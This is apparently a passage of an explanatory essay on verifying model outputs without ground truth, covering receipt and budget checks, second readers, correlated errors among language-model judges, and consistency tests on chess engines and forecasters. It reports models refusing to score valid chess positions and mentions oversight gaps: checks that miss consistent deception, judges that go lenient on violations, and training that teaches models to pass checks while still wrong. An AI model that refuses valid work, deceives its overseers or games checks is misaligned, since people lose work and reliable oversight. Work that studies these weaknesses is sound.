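When an output breaks a rule, one option is to ask the model again. Hemmer and colleagues tested this by having Pixtral produce up to 16 varied answers for each receipt and keeping one that passed. If several passed, they kept the one the model had given the highest average probability.

| Answers per CORD receipt | Accepted, per 100 | F1-score of those accepted | Fully correct, per 100 |
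|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 74.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 60 | 71.3 | 3 |
| 8 | 76 | 74.5 | 3 |
| 16 | 83 | 71.5 | 3 |

The last column again follows from the published percentages. With 16 answers instead of one, the filters accepted 39 more receipts, but only one more was fully correct. Hemmer and colleagues present the increase in accepted receipts as a gain, and it may be one for their purpose, because the average quality of the accepted fields hardly changed. But repeated attempts are risky for anyone who takes a pass as a sign that a receipt is right, because each attempt that could find the right answer could also produce a wrong one that happens to add up. With a weak model, wrong answers that add up are far more common than right ones. On SROIE, the share of accepted receipts rose from 20 to 51 percent, and none of them was fully correct.

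Hemmer and colleagues mainly wanted to use the accepted outputs as training data. They used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They trained three small models on Pixtral's answers, once on all of them and once on only the accepted ones. Filtering improved F1-scores in every case, by 2.0 to 7.7 points on CORD and by 2.1 to 2.5 points on SROIE.

Training changed how often outputs passed the checks much more than how often they were correct. On CORD, the share of outputs that satisfied the equations rose by 15 to 19 points. Document accuracy rose from 5 to 6 percent for one model and from 6 to 8 percent for another, but fell from 9 to 7 percent for the third. The models learned to produce outputs that add up because they were trained on such outputs, most of which still contained errors.

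### When the document itself may be wrong

A bank checking a mortgage application instead wants to know whether the applicant's pay slip adds up, since one that doesn't may be faulty or forged. Sometimes the correct output is that the slip breaks the rule, and an error in reading the slip can hide the discrepancy the bank is looking for. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for such checks from BMO, a Canadian bank.

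Shu and colleagues give the example of a pay slip with five deductions that add up to 7,733.44, although the slip states a total of 7,633.44. A language model that checks the sum can wrongly pass the slip in two ways. It may change one of the deductions from 660.50 to 560.50, which makes the sum match the stated total, or it may copy all five correctly and then write that they add up to 7,633.44.

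To prevent the wrong sum, the model writes only the formula, and an ordinary program calculates the result. A second call to a language model then compares the formula with the bank's rule and can send the formula back up to twice. The program can't detect that a 660.50 in the formula has been changed to 560.50, since it calculates with whatever numbers it receives. A verbatim filter like the one in Hemmer's system would catch the change, unless 560.50 also appeared elsewhere on the slip.

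Shu and colleagues tested the system on about 1,000 scanned documents from mortgage applications, using several dozen rules from the bank, and compared its answers with those of the bank's experts. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. For rules with extra conditions, such as how to round or which deductions to count, 7 percent of the system's answers differed from the experts', compared with 56 percent when the model did the sums itself. For plain sums, 5 percent of the system's answers differed, compared with 10 percent when the model did the sums itself.

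Even with the program doing the arithmetic, the model had an error rate of 66 percent on the rules with conditions when it worked from page images alone, without the extracted text and tables. A model can also apply a rule to the wrong numbers. In another of the paper's examples, a pay slip lists three earnings, a subtotal of 1,663.44, and a deduction of 38.44 that brings gross pay to 1,625.00. The model adds the subtotal as if it were a fourth earning, and adds the deduction instead of subtracting it. It gets 3,365.32 and reports a violation on a correct slip. A false alarm like this can lead the bank to investigate an honest applicant.

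### Longer documents and newer models

Budget documents suit arithmetic checks because they print totals at many levels. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to read the 2020–21 budget of the Indian state of Karnataka, which fills 1,054 pages in seven volumes. They had no ground truth, so they relied on 2,311 checks, and 1,952 (84 percent) passed.

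There were two kinds of checks. In 1,634 of them, the program added up the individual spending items and compared the sum with the printed total, and about 80 percent passed. In the other 677, it compared two statements of the same total from different tables in the budget, and 96 percent agreed. The lower pass rate for sums is to be expected, because a sum check depends on every item in the group being right, while a comparison depends on only two numbers. Here a dropped row does make the sum check fail, because the model reads the total from the page instead of leaving a program to calculate it.

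The 84 percent is the share of checks that passed, not the share of numbers that the model read correctly, although Aggarwal and colleagues describe the results as a way to get accuracy figures without ground truth. In one failed check, the program compared four columns of figures and two of them matched. A single wrong number can fail a check that covers dozens of correct ones, which makes the pass rate too low as a measure of accuracy. Errors that cancel out would make it too high. The checks are more useful for finding errors, because the program prints the page and row of each failure for someone to inspect.

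*Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that a commercial tool got 94 percent of fields right and passed 93 percent of its consistency checks. One check requires the net amount, the tax and any rounding adjustment to add up to the gross amount. The two percentages don't confirm each other, even though they are close. If every field had an independent 6 percent chance of being wrong, all four amounts in that check would be right only 78 percent of the time. So the errors probably clustered together or were mostly in fields that the checks don't cover, or else some wrong amounts passed.

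Developers still use such rules in systems built on newer models. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that extracts company accounts with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then checks whether the subtotals match their rows and whether total assets equal liabilities plus equity. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes a similar system for investment statements, in which a program flags any holding whose value differs from quantity times price. A person then compares the sum of the holdings in each account with the printed total before any data enters the portfolio records.

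Models still make many errors on harder tasks. In *FinBalance* (2026), models turn a bundle of invoices, bank statements and contracts into a balance sheet, and the best one got the balance sheet exactly right in 46 percent of cases. The accounting equation catches only some of these errors. If a model records a purchase of equipment as a purchase of inventory, the sheet still balances because both are assets. *FinVerBench* (2026) tests whether language models can find planted errors in company accounts, but it defines an error as a violation of at least one constraint. Even a perfect score would therefore not show how a model handles errors that violate no constraint.

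Arithmetic seems to be one of the weaker signals for a bank that wants to process documents without human review. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that combined several kinds of evidence about each extracted field. The work used two models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on real and synthetic invoices and on advertising orders. The first group of signals measures whether the print is legible and matches the output of a separate text-recognition system. The second measures whether the value sits where that field usually sits on similar pages. The third contains the rules, including arithmetic, check digits and date formats, and a check of whether a second model gives the same answer.

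A program learned from labelled documents how to turn these signals into a probability that the field is correct. Position on the page accounted for 49 percent of the signals' influence on that probability, legibility for 39 percent, and the rules and the second model together for about 12 percent. These percentages measure how much each signal moved the estimate, not how much worse the system would be without it. Arithmetic rules also can't check names or addresses, so their share is bound to be small when most fields contain no amounts.

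Together, the signals let the bank approve between 49 and 72 percent of fields automatically, with errors in at most 10 percent of the approved fields. Using the models' stated confidence instead, it could approve at most 7 percent. But the 10 percent limit applies to individual fields. If errors were independent and occurred at exactly that rate, a form with ten approved fields would be fully correct only about 35 percent of the time.

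## What does comparison with a second source add?

When software drops a line from an invoice and recomputes the totals, arithmetic can't detect the error, but a comparison with the buyer's purchase order can. The order for the earlier example lists 4 items at 30.00 and 2 items at 15.50, so the comparison reveals the missing line. It also reveals two other errors that passed the arithmetic checks. If the software reads "4 at 30.00" as "3 at 40.00", both the quantity and the price differ from the order. If it loses every decimal separator, the price is 3,000 in its output and 30.00 on the order.

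Many companies also compare the invoice with the delivery note, which accountants call three-way matching. If the supplier ships only 3 of the 4 items but bills for all of them, the invoice adds up and agrees with the order. Only the delivery note shows that the buyer would overpay by 30.00 plus tax. In this case the software has read everything correctly, but the bill is wrong. Matching rules are soft because a mismatch may not be an error. The last item may arrive next week, or the two firms may have agreed a new price by phone.

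Bank statements have a hard rule of this kind, since each opening balance must equal the previous closing balance. Suppose a March statement opens at 2,400.00, lists deposits of 900.00 and withdrawals of 650.00, and closes at 2,650.00. If the software overlooks a withdrawal of 150.00 and calculates the closing balance itself, it gets 2,800.00, and its figures for March add up. The error shows up only in the comparison with the April statement, which opens at 2,650.00. The comparison also exposes a missing statement, unless the balance was the same at the start and end of the missing month. It doesn't catch the loss of decimal separators on every statement, because March then closes and April opens at 265,000. It also doesn't catch an overlooked deposit and withdrawal of the same size, because all the balances are still right.

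Sums and check digits don't show whether a valid account number belongs to somebody else. A buyer can catch this by looking up the supplier in its own register and comparing the account on file with the one on the invoice. The lookup also catches a forged invoice that gives a different, valid account. It raises a false alarm when a supplier really has changed banks. It is useless if a clerk has already updated the register from the forged invoice, because both account numbers then come from the same source.

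### How often two readers are both wrong

The value of a second source depends on whether its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one source doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. Suppose two readers, who may be people or programs, each get 5 percent of fields wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of fields. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share is

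p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the error rate of each reader. A correlation of 1 means that they always err on the same fields.

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 8.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.20% | 7.6% |
| 0.56 | 2.91% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 5.00% | 0% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the share of fields that both readers get wrong. The last column can mislead a tester who has no ground truth, because the readers disagree less often as the correlation rises. They then look more reliable, although each makes as many mistakes as before.

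When both readers are wrong, a comparison misses the error only if they write the same wrong value. If one reads 31.00 as 37.00 and the other reads it as 81.00, the difference shows that something is wrong. If independent readers chose the same wrong value one time in ten when both were wrong, the comparison would miss an error on 0.025 percent of fields, or one in 4,000. But if a smudge makes the 1 look like a 7, both readers will probably write 37.00. A yes-or-no field has only one wrong value, so the comparison misses the error whenever both readers are wrong.

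### Typing the data twice

Clinical researchers have used this kind of comparison for decades. In double data entry, two people independently type the same paper forms into a database, and a third person settles any differences. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The pooled rate was 0.29 percent of fields when one person typed the data and 0.14 percent with double entry.

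Halving the errors is a much smaller gain than we would expect if typists' errors were independent. Two typists who each erred on 0.29 percent of fields would then both be wrong on about 8 fields in a million, but the reported rate of 0.14 percent is 1,400 in a million. This gap does not measure how correlated typists' errors are, because the two rates come mostly from different studies, few of which were controlled comparisons, and because the person who settles the differences can also make mistakes. Garza and colleagues note that differences in how researchers count errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more, which is as large as the gain from the second typist.

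Comparing two entries of the same data can reveal an error only where the entries differ. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that the two entries differed on 0.02 to 2.12 percent of values at four study sites. A laboratory supervisor corrected these values, and the paper gives a final error rate of 0 percent. That rate is the share of differences left unresolved. The share of wrong values could be higher, because the supervisor had no difference to look at where both entries contained the same mistake.

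Typing errors are fairly random. According to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers four trials of a drug against intestinal worms, double entry works better than the alternatives even when one person types everything twice. Repeating the scan would not work for Kriesel's second scanner, which made the same substitutions on every run. In the worm trials, double entry removed errors but had little effect on the conclusions about the drug.

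### Using a second model

A language model can also act as the second reader. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* tested one on extracting data from medical studies and found that it agreed with human reviewers 92.4 percent of the time and got 5.2 percent of the data wrong.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, developed a cheaper method in which the second model doesn't have to produce an answer. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the question and the answer. At each token (a word or part of a word), the second model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The method looks up the probability p of the token that the first model actually wrote. For an answer of T tokens, the score is

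exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log p over the T tokens).

This score is called perplexity, and it is high when the second model gives the answer a low probability. For a one-token answer, it is 1 divided by that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 2 and a probability of 0.01 gives a score of 100. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability, which flags the error.

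Gorbett and Jana measured how well such scores separate wrong answers from right ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty about its own answer. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58. On trivia questions without a source text, the first model's uncertainty was slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.75.

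They also tried other ways to use extra computation, on pairs where the second model's accuracy was more than five percentage points higher than the first's.

| Signal that the answer is wrong | MMLU | Trivia, no source text | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's perplexity | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model answers too, and the answers differ | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| First model answers ten times, and the meanings vary | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
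| Second model gives a verdict on the answer | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Having the second model solve the problem itself was by far the best option in mathematics, although it takes more compute than reading the answer once. Asking the second model whether the first answer was correct hardly worked.

The results varied greatly between pairs. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B on MMLU, perplexity scored 0.90, while OLMo's own uncertainty scored 0.50. But when Qwen checked Mistral-7B on trivia questions with a source text, Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85, while perplexity scored only 0.42, so it was on average higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that the two models share. Their seven models had at most about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models.

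### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Software engineers had tested the assumption of independence long before. N-version programming extends the pseudo-oracle to several teams, who work separately from one specification. All their programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, noted that two earlier experiments had taken agreement between programs as proof that they were correct, so errors shared by the programs could have gone unnoticed. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to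 discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

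Their tables also show how close the overlap between two programs could be. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on every one of them. If the Irvine program's failures had been independent, it would probably have failed on none of the 323. (A failure could be in any of 241 yes-or-no results, so the two programs may not always have produced the same wrong output.)

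About half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more programs. One of these faults arose when students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They could do this by measuring an angle, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Neither mistake came from the specification or from contact between students. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that testing tends to remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

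The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. Proponents of N-version programming criticized the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the experiment had done. Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers can't calculate the benefit of using several programs by multiplying failure rates, though using several may still help.

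### Language models share mistakes too

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that pairs of models got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the two models in a pair gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies.

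Some of this overlap would occur even between unrelated models, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by estimating from other models how tempting each wrong option was. The 38 models they studied still shared more errors than chance would predict. To find pairs that share fewer, they compressed the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended questions and measured how many patterns two models' texts had in common. The pairs with the least in common had about half as much excess overlap in their errors as the pairs with the most. The relationship was fairly weak for individual pairs, though, so this measure can't replace a test on questions with known answers.

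Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. This may offset some of the benefit of using a better model as a checker. The finding held after they corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. For example, two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions.

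Goel and colleagues also had models grade written answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51 percent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 percent. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found that all nine graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

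Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Since there were only two options, models that erred together chose the same wrong response, and comparing their choices would have missed the error.

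Adding more models helps less than one might hope. A common formula for how many independent votes k correlated votes are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the models would almost never have all been wrong together. Kohli's ground truth was the majority view of 100 people, and some of the questions are ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible.

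A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

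One remedy is to pair models of different kinds. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones, but the small models were right only about 66 percent of the time. Given their averages, two leading models would both be wrong on about 4.8 percent of pairs and disagree on 6.5 percent. A leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 3.6 percent but disagree on 35 percent. Using a small model as the checker therefore catches somewhat more errors, but someone has to settle five times as many disagreements, most of them caused by the small model's mistakes.

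### When two sources disagree

The first step is to look at the originals again to separate a misreading from a real discrepancy. If the software read 4 items and the delivery note lists 3, a person can check whether the invoice shows a 4. If it does, the software read it correctly, and the firm can ask its supplier about the difference.

When two readers disagree about the same page, arithmetic can often settle it. If one reads the second line of the example invoice as 31.00 and the other as 37.00, only the first reading fits the subtotal of 151.00. A third reader can also break the tie, but only if it is unlikely to share the error. Automatically accepting the answer most models give is risky because they may all have made the same error.

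If the documents conflict, which one to trust depends on the fact in question. The order is good evidence of the agreed price, and the delivery note is better evidence of how many items arrived. Neither can confirm a new bank account. For that, the buyer should call the supplier on a phone number that was on file before the invoice came, since a forged invoice may carry the forger's number.

Sometimes it is possible to act on a disagreement between two sources without deciding which is right. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system in Sweden that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, since the crew could land safely without that system. A firm can similarly hold a payment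 until someone resolves the mismatch.

### Two copies of one record

Two documents that take a fact from the same earlier record count as one source for that fact. If a price list is wrong for 2 percent of products, and the buyer's orders and the supplier's invoices both take their prices from it, the orders and invoices will agree on the wrong prices for those products. A third document based on the list would agree as well.

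Double data entry can expose typing errors but not a mistake that a nurse made when filling in the form, because both typists copy the same form. In Garza and colleagues' analysis, copying information out of medical records had an error rate of 6.57 percent, more than twenty times the rate for typing by one person. Two language models have the same problem if they both work from the output of one text-recognition program. If that program has turned 31.00 into 37.00, both models will probably report 37.00, however different their training was. Giving the second model the page image instead removes this shared cause of error.

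Copies are still useful for checking whether software has read a number correctly. Even if officials printed two tables of the Karnataka budget from one database, the software had to read each number separately, so matching totals are evidence that it read them correctly, though not that the state budgeted those amounts.

Whether a document is a copy can also depend on how people do their work. A delivery note is a separate source if someone in the warehouse counted the boxes. If a clerk copied the quantity from the order instead, the invoice will match both the order and the delivery note even when a box is missing.

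## How are checks written for models stronger than the people judging them?

When a chess program plays far better than any human, no separate record of the right move exists, and another program of the same strength may make the same mistakes. Fluri and colleagues therefore used logical rules that compare a model's answers with one another. Later researchers have applied several of these rules to newer models.

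### Four rules for a chess program

They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. They let it search 400 positions before it scored a board, which is enough for it to play better than any human. The score, q, runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so if d is the probability of a draw,

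probability of winning = (q + 1 − d) / 2.

For example, a score of 0.4 with a 20 percent chance of a draw means that the player to move has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of losing.

A chess beginner can't tell whether a score of 0.4 is right for a given position, but can see that certain pairs of positions must have matching scores. Sometimes a player has only one legal move, for example because the king is in check and can escape to only one square. Playing a forced move can't change who should win, so the positions before and after it must have the same score.

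Another rule comes from the symmetry of the board. A tester can rotate or reflect the board without affecting the game if the position has no pawns, which move in only one direction, and no castling, which requires the king and rook to be on their home squares. In any position, if White takes over Black's pieces and turn, and Black takes over White's, the player to move has the same prospects as before.

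Finally, the score should hardly change when the program plays the move it recommends, because the score already assumes best play by both sides. The score may drift slightly as the game nears its end and the outcome becomes less uncertain, and Fluri and colleagues don't count such changes as failures.

### Rare but large mistakes

They tested the symmetry rule on 200,000 generated positions with eight pieces and no pawns, since such positions are rare in master games. They tested the other rules on 400,000 positions from master-level games. The table shows how often two scores that should match differed by more than a given amount.

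| Rule | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White and Black | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large violations are rare, but 0.09 percent of 200,000 positions is about 180. Rotating the board or swapping the sides changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. The rows are not quite comparable, because each pawnless position had seven chances to fail, one for each rotation or reflection.

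Some violations matter in play. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move gave White an opportunity for checkmate.

More search reduces violations, but slowly. With eight times as much search, violations of the recommended-move rule fell by a factor of 3 at the lowest threshold (from 19.5 to 6.5 percent) and by a factor of 6.6 at a threshold of 0.25 (from 0.2 to 0.03 percent). If the trend continued, making violations at the lowest threshold ten times rarer would take about 80 times as much search.

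Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to look for boards whose score changed after a half-turn. The algorithm keeps the boards with the largest violations, swaps pieces between them, makes small random changes, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. Random sampling found differences above 0.75 on 0.01 percent of boards, while the algorithm found them on 0.09 percent. Two repeat runs gave 0.2 and 0.08 percent. Because the algorithm selects for failure, its rates don't describe ordinary play.

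Stronger models may violate consistency checks so rarely that only a directed search can find the violations. Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a model because a search found no violations. These checks would also miss a model that deceived people consistently.

Programs of equal strength can also differ in consistency. The same tests covered two versions of Stockfish, another leading chess program, each given enough search to play about as well as Leela. Swapping White and Black changed the score by more than 0.25 in 4.7 percent of positions for the version with a neural network, and in 1.4 percent for the version with a hand-written formula. But the version with the formula needed about fifty times as much search to reach that strength. With only as much search as the neural network version, it was about as inconsistent or worse.

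### Is a violation a bug?

Manuel Méndez and colleagues reported in 2023 that Stockfish often broke similar rules when it looked ten half-moves ahead. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced that result in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. When they then had the program search 20 half-moves ahead on 21,000 positions from real online games, violations of more than 0.3 pawns almost disappeared. For each position in a sample of 200 realistic ones, the program stopped breaking the rules beyond some depth. But on the original test set, which included random positions and puzzles, violations persisted at depth 20.

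One example is a position from a game Magnus Carlsen played. At depth 20, Stockfish put White 0.66 pawns ahead. With the two sides swapped, it put Black 2.17 pawns ahead. From depth 25 onwards, the two scores agreed within the tolerance.

Martin and colleagues traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. The program skips lines that look worse than those it has already examined, so the order of moves affects which lines it skips. They changed the code to list moves in matching order on both boards. At depth 10, this removed 95 percent of the differences on random positions and 64 percent on positions from real games. At depth 20, it fully removed only about 10 and 5 percent, respectively.

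They conclude that the behaviour is "a feature, not a bug", because enforcing a matching order would slow the program down without making it play noticeably better. But if two equivalent boards get different scores, at least one score is wrong, whatever the cause. A developer may reasonably accept rough estimates from a shallow search, while someone who has to act on a single estimate needs to know how rough it is. The modified code removed violations without noticeably improving play, so fewer violations don't necessarily mean better judgment.

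### Language models at the board

Language models break the chess consistency rules far more often than chess programs do. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested six models from late 2025 on 500 pairs of positions for each rule. They counted a pair as consistent if its two scores were within three pawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. When they rotated pawnless boards by 180 degrees, the best model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was consistent on only 10.6 percent of pairs. When they reflected boards from left to right, the best model was consistent on 76 percent.

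Many of these failures came from misreading the board. The models received each position as a string of letters and digits, and they refused to score 1,367 of the rotated positions. In 818 of those refusals, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although each side always had exactly one. A violation alone would not have shown whether a model had misjudged the position or misread it.

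The refusals also distort the averages. GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap between the scores of rotated pairs, but it gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 of the 500 pairs. DeepSeek's much lower average came from only 32 pairs. Leaving out refusals therefore rewards a model for not answering, much as the receipt checks favoured models that extracted fewer amounts.

Five of the six models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to newer models that do. On the other rules, ranking the models by consistency gave the same order as ranking them by agreement with Stockfish, except that the top two were swapped. This is encouraging for settings with no stronger reference to compare against, but six models is a small sample.

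In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with problems from the board game Go, asking models to choose the best of four moves. The models chose the corresponding move 60 percent of the time after a half-turn of the board, 64 percent after a reflection and 78 percent after a swap of the colours. These figures are rough because each model received only ten problems.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

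For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from early 2023, with four kinds of check.

The negation check used 175 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and whether they will hold half or fewer. The violation is how far the two probabilities are from summing to 1. The paraphrase check used 104 questions, each worded in four ways, and measured the largest gap between the answers.

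The monotonicity check used forecasts of 50 quantities in five years between 2025 and 2040. The men's 100-metre record, for example, can't get slower over time. The violation score is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the order they should follow. The score is 0 if the forecasts are in the right order and 1 if the order is reversed.

The last check used Bayes' rule on 51 pairs of events, for example that the Republicans win the 2024 presidential election (A) and that they win the popular vote (B). There are two ways to calculate the probability that both happen, and they must agree:

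P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B).

The violation is the square root of the difference between the two sides. The table shows how often each violation exceeded 0.2, the threshold for a strong violation. The last column shows results for GPT-4 when prompted to write the opposite question and make sure its two answers added up to one.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
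|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Random variation explains only a small part of the inconsistency in GPT-3.5-turbo's answers. When the model received the same question four times in identical words, about 6 percent of the tests showed a strong violation, compared with about 30 percent when the wording changed.

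The Bayes figures look the worst, but this check is also the strictest. A forecaster who believes that P(A) is 0.52, P(B given A) is 0.82, P(B) is 0.48 and P(A given B) is 0.888 satisfies Bayes' rule. If those beliefs are rounded to the nearest 5 percent, the two products that should be equal become 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 and 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. The violation score is the square root of the difference, about 0.22, so rounding alone has produced a strong violation. Both models often answered in multiples of 5 percent. Fluri and colleagues consider rounding too small to matter, which is right for negation, where it can move the sum by at most 0.05. For Bayes' rule, it may account for some of the violations and hide some of GPT-4's improvement. Later work measured such checks on a common scale, by how much a trader could earn from the inconsistent forecasts.

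The prompting experiment tested whether a model that improves on one check also improves on others, which matters because testers can check only a limited number of rules. Strong negation violations fell from 19 to 5, but paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18 and Bayes violations from 30 to 35. Fluri and colleagues call this "a small bit of evidence" that improvement on one check doesn't necessarily carry over to others. The evidence looks even weaker in their appendix, where the same prompt reduced paraphrase violations from 15 to 10 and Bayes violations from 38 to 32 when GPT-4 was set to answer more randomly. A different prompt, which told the models to first put each question into a standard wording, didn't clearly improve results even on the paraphrase check.

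### Legal decisions

People often disagree about the right legal decision, but some pairs of decisions are hard to defend together. Fluri and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation in a case, and then reworded one fact in each of 500 cases. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction changed only in cases where the model had been close to 50 percent. Rewording the fact to which the classifier gave the most weight reversed half of its predictions of no violation and 7 percent of its predictions of a violation. They had to look inside the model to find that fact, which outsiders usually can't do with commercial systems.

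They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They wrote ten altered versions of each record, five worse and five better, by changing the charge or the number of earlier offences. In 78 cases (5 percent), the model's decision moved in the wrong direction. For example, it would have granted one suspect bail only if the suspect had committed an additional crime. Only ten of the 78 switched between yes and no. The rest involved the answer "undecided", although the prompt had demanded a yes or no.

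The decisions could have been bad despite the low rate. The records contained only a few facts, which made it easy for a model to follow a simple rule. A model that denied bail to everyone with three convictions would never fail the check, however unjust its decisions were.

A model that always gives the same verdict passes every paraphrase test, so testers also need cases in which the verdict has to change. *PROSE* (2026), which addresses legal prediction models' tendency to favour guilty verdicts, uses a language model to write such cases. The language model is prompted to write guilty and innocent versions of one case that differ in a single element of the offence. It is told not to use explanations such as self-defence or mental disorder, which would change the verdict for another reason.

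Developers also use models to judge whether another AI system has followed its rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on a rule when it sees that rule alone and when it sees the full set. With the full set, verdicts changed significantly for 65 to 79 percent of the rules, depending on the model, and almost always became more lenient. The test included OpenAI's rules for its own models, and one affected rule requires a model to act within an agreed scope of autonomy. The paper treats this leniency as a failure to flag real violations. But the full set may contain genuine exceptions that make the more lenient verdict correct, so someone has to look at the individual cases.

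### Finding rules in an unfamiliar domain

Each of these checks starts by changing the question in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, even when the answer itself is unknown.

| Kind of rule | Change to the question | Effect on the right answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
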